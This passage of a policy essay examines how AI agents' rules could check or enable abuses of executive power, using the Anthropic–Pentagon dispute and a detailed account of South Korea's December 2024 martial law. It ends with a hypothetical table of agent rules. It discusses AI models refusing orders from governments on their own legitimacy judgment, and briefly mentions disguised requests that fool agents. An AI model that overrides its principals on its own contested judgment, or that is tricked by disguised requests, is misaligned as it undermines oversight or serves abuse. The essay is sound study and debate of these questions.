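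Anthropic does not want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on the law requiring them, noting that laws can fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power or can change in ways that make them more likely. In Germany in 1933, a model that had absorbed this view might have refused to carry out decrees under the Enabling Act, which a strictly law-following agent would have obeyed. But such a model has to judge legitimacy for itself, and a government can fairly ask why a company's view of legitimacy should limit elected officials. This is a version of the Pentagon's complaint, and it is stronger against such a model than against an agent that enforces statutes.

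Anthropic's constitution leaves two gaps. First, it covers general-use Claude models, and Anthropic says some specialized models don't fully fit it. Military models may be among these, so the provisions on illegitimate power may be missing where they are needed most. Second, Claude is supposed to accept legitimate correction and retraining while people cannot yet verify an AI's values. It may decline to help, but it should not sabotage or deceive those who oversee it, so whoever controls its training can remove its refusals. Anthropic controls the training now, but a government that could use the Defense Production Act to demand a different model would control it too.

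### Replacing the supplier

A rule about overrides matters only if the executive cannot obtain an unconstrained model. The Pentagon reached a new agreement with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, and it could also train its own model. A law on overrides therefore also has to govern which AI agents the executive may buy, build and use, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposed funding condition would.

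Replacing an AI supplier can take months. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors had built Claude into some of the systems they supplied. During that time the government still depended on a company it had called a risk. A supplier's refusal can therefore cause delay and publicity, which may be enough to stop a hurried or secret plan, but it will not stop the executive if it has time to change suppliers before giving the order.

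Congress could close part of this gap by limiting military AI by statute. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for instance, would apply whichever company won the contract. "Any lawful use" would no longer include such surveillance, and a law-following agent would refuse it as it would an unlawful search. Because Anthropic's exclusion would then be law, the objection that a private company was dictating to the military would no longer apply.

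The ban's effect would then depend largely on whether the statute let the executive waive it, since a law-following agent would accept a waiver that Congress had authorized. If the defense secretary could waive the ban by certifying that national security required it, the official it was meant to restrain could lift it alone. Congress could instead limit each waiver to a named operation and a few weeks, and require a vote of both houses to extend it. For surveillance, it could omit the waiver and rely on a court, with an emergency procedure like FISA's.

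## Martial law in South Korea in December 2024

South Korea's president can declare martial law alone but must lift it if a majority of the legislature, the National Assembly, demands it. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the Assembly before its members could vote. The members still managed to vote to lift martial law, and it ended after about six hours.

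### The constitutional rule

Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, allows the president to proclaim martial law when a war, an armed conflict or a similar emergency makes it necessary to use troops. The stronger form of martial law allows special measures affecting warrants, free speech, the press, public meetings, and the powers of the executive and the courts. This list does not include the National Assembly's powers. Another article protects Assembly members from arrest during a session without the Assembly's consent, unless they are caught committing a crime.

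The president must comply when a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members, at least 151, asks for martial law to end. Unlike a US president facing a resolution to end an emergency, he has no veto. But the vote does not lift martial law by itself, and the president still has to do that through a Cabinet meeting, as Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* explained that night.

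Article 77 lets the Assembly end martial law but does not require the president to get its approval first. Article 76 comes closer to requiring authorization. It lets the president issue emergency orders with the force of law, for example in a financial crisis, but he must promptly ask the Assembly to approve them, and they lose effect if it does not. A president who keeps legislators out of their chamber cannot get that approval, but the same blockade helps him under Article 77, because martial law continues until they vote to end it.

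### The night of December 3

The opposition controlled the Assembly and had spent two years impeaching Yoon's officials and blocking his plans. Shortly before declaring martial law, Yoon told the prime minister and nine other ministers that he was about to do so. The Constitutional Court later found that this was not the Cabinet deliberation the law requires. According to its judgment, *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), Yoon also did not get the ministers' signatures or notify the Assembly.

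**10:27 p.m.** Yoon declared martial law on television. A decree followed that banned the activities of the Assembly, regional assemblies and political parties.

At 10:46 p.m., the army asked for permission to fly helicopters through Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times because he could not get a clear answer about their purpose, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40.

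Yoon called the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times that night, and before midnight Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Officers at the Seoul police command center disagreed about whether they had to enforce the decree. According to testimony in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*, a deputy chief who had passed the bar exam told them that in an emergency the decree "has legal effect". The Seoul commissioner then ordered them by radio to follow it. Some legislators climbed over the wall, and others never got in.

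After midnight, soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, where legislators and citizens had barricaded the entrances. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the army's special warfare commander, Kwak Jong-geun, and others to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people", because there did not seem to be enough members present for a vote. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reports Lee's testimony that Kwak passed him the order between 12:50 and 1:00 and told him to cut the electricity if necessary.

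**About 1 a.m.** All 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to demand an end to martial law.

An army operations officer says he received an order at about 2 a.m. to check how many more troops were available. The martial law commander denies giving it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other*.

**4:30 a.m.** Yoon and his Cabinet lifted martial law.

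Yoon's side disputes that he ordered the removal of legislators. His defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that he had told commanders to bring out "yowon", or personnel, a word that sounds like the Korean for legislators (The Korea Times, 2025). Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, testified that Yoon told him to kick down the door and drag people out, but he did not think Yoon used the word "lawmaker" (Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Ordered to Break Down the Door and Drag Them Out*). The court's finding is easier to believe than the minister's explanation, because the only people worth removing were the legislators who were about to vote.

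### Who refused and who obeyed

Few of the people involved refused outright. Kwak first passed the order on. He told a parliamentary committee a week later that he had judged it to be wrong and stopped it without telling the president, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. Police chief Cho sealed off the Assembly but testified that he had decided not to carry out a separate order to arrest legislators (Financial News, 2025).

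Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is the most disputed. His superior ordered him to bring out the legislators, and he told his troops to wait on the far side of Seogang Bridge. I-CONnect treats him as a hero for this. But special prosecutors have since charged him over the deployment of troops to the Assembly, arguing that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders" (Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, they have evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. That could mean he was preparing to carry out the order, or only that he wanted to avoid bloodshed.

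When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to "the resistance of citizens and the passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Moon Hyung-bae, who had presided, later explained this wording in Asia Business Daily's *Moon Hyungbae*. Yoon had argued that he never meant martial law to last. Moon said the justices thought it would have been difficult to end if citizens had not resisted and the troops and police had done their jobs actively. He said none of the justices objected to the wording.

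### The criminal cases

On February 19, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The court based the conviction on his sending troops to stop the Assembly from functioning. It did not hold that declaring martial law illegally is an insurrection in itself. The presiding judge worried that such a rule would deter presidents from using the army in a real emergency, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026).

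The court sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years in prison, the national police chief to 12, the Seoul commissioner to 10 and the head of the Assembly's guards to three. It acquitted two other defendants, a retired colonel and a police official, because prosecutors had not proved that they knew and shared the plan's purpose. In sentencing Yoon, it considered efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force (Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). Both sides appealed. The Seoul High Court will rule on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

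One of Yoon's other convictions is already final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation afterward, and using his security forces to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

In a separate case, an appeals court on December 4, 2026, cut Yoon's sentence for ordering drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors argued that he wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law. If they are right, even an honest check on whether an emergency existed might not have stopped him, because he could have caused a real one.

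Former prime minister Han Duck-soo faces a retrial. In November the Supreme Court overturned his 15-year sentence, rejecting the charges over his conduct before the declaration. But it held that he took part in the insurrection by pressing ministers to sign the decree afterward (Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026).

### Whether the vote would have worked alone

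The Assembly's right to end martial law and the reluctance of the people enforcing it were separate checks, and the vote would probably have failed without that reluctance. It passed with 39 votes to spare, so soldiers could have prevented a majority by removing 40 of the 190 members present. Refusals of clearance also delayed the helicopters, which arrived 54 minutes after the first request. Without those refusals, some of the troops could have entered the building while many legislators were still on their way.

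It is impossible to be sure, because the barricades might have held long enough anyway, or the members might have gathered somewhere else. But the defense minister had ordered a search for the locations of 14 people, including the speaker and the party leaders, so that soldiers could arrest them if necessary. It would have been hard to gather 151 members if they were in hiding.

Reluctance alone might not have been enough either. Soldiers who delay without refusing can still give in, and Yoon and his defense minister kept pressing them. The vote gave everyone a public, legal reason to stop. Yoon still took more than three hours to comply, and SBS reported that prosecutors allege he talked of declaring martial law again if necessary. His duty to comply would have done little to constrain him if the army had been willing to ignore the vote with him.

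### Replacing the troops with AI agents

Suppose AI agents had managed Seoul's airspace, directed the police and controlled armed robots at the Assembly. Their designers could have given them one of three rules about martial law. The table assumes the agents follow their rule reliably.

| Moment | Accept the president's declaration | Accept it until the Assembly votes | Never obstruct the Assembly |
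|---|---|---|---|
| 10:46 p.m.: helicopters request clearance | Clear them | Clear them | Ask their purpose, and refuse if it is to stop the Assembly |
| Before midnight: police receive the order to seal the gates | Keep legislators out | Keep legislators out | Let legislators in |
| Before 1 a.m.: order to drag people out | Remove the legislators | Remove the legislators | Refuse |
| After a vote, if there is one | Continue until the president lifts martial law | Stop | Still refuse to act against the Assembly |

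Agents that accepted the declaration as a release would have acted like the deputy police chief who thought the decree had legal effect, but they would have acted without the delays. They would probably have emptied the chamber before 151 members reached it. The declaration would have worked as an override, since the Constitutional Court found that the conditions for martial law did not exist.

Under a rule that ends the release when the Assembly votes, agents do exactly what the first group does until the vote, including preventing it, even though the rule looks like a faithful copy of Article 77. The rule helps only if legislators reach the chamber in time to vote. It would then be useful between 1:00 and 4:30 a.m., when human officers may have been counting reinforcements. But the designers would have to make the agents stop at the vote, because martial law legally continues until the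 Cabinet lifts it. The agents would also need a source of news that the president could not cut off.

Agents with a rule never to obstruct the Assembly would not need to decide whether the emergency is real. They could accept martial law for other purposes, such as guarding power stations during an invasion, while letting legislators meet and vote. The rule would therefore leave the president's military powers largely intact. The constitution already supports treating the Assembly differently, since it allows no special measures against it and assumes that its members can vote. The February verdict similarly distinguishes an illegal declaration from the use of force to stop the Assembly.

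The rule would not have protected everything that Yoon attacked. Troops also entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, took phones from its staff and filmed its computer systems. Martial law can relax warrant requirements, so an agent that guarded only the Assembly might have helped with the search. It could have refused if it had also checked for a signed proclamation, because Yoon had none when he announced martial law. A president who expected that check would get the signatures first, but he would then need his ministers' cooperation.

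The agents also could not always tell when they were obstructing the Assembly. A request to fly helicopters to central Seoul looks routine, and an officer could falsely claim that the troops were going to protect the legislators. Hall's tests of disguised requests suggest that such a lie could work. There are also legitimate reasons to clear a parliament building, such as a bomb. The agents could evacuate it at the speaker's request instead of the president's, although a plotter might then try to impersonate the speaker.

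A stricter rule would have agents refuse all martial law tasks until the Assembly approved them. Under this rule, Yoon would have gained nothing by blocking the Assembly's doors. But Seoul is close to the North Korean border, and an attack could prevent legislators from meeting just when the army most needed its emergency powers. A rule that protects only the Assembly's ability to vote avoids this problem.

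We can only guess how a real president would respond. The district court did not consider Yoon's plan highly sophisticated. A president who knew that AI agents would refuse might prepare better, use loyal human troops or change the agents' instructions beforehand. If he could change those instructions on the night itself, agents built to protect the Assembly could start blocking its doors within minutes.
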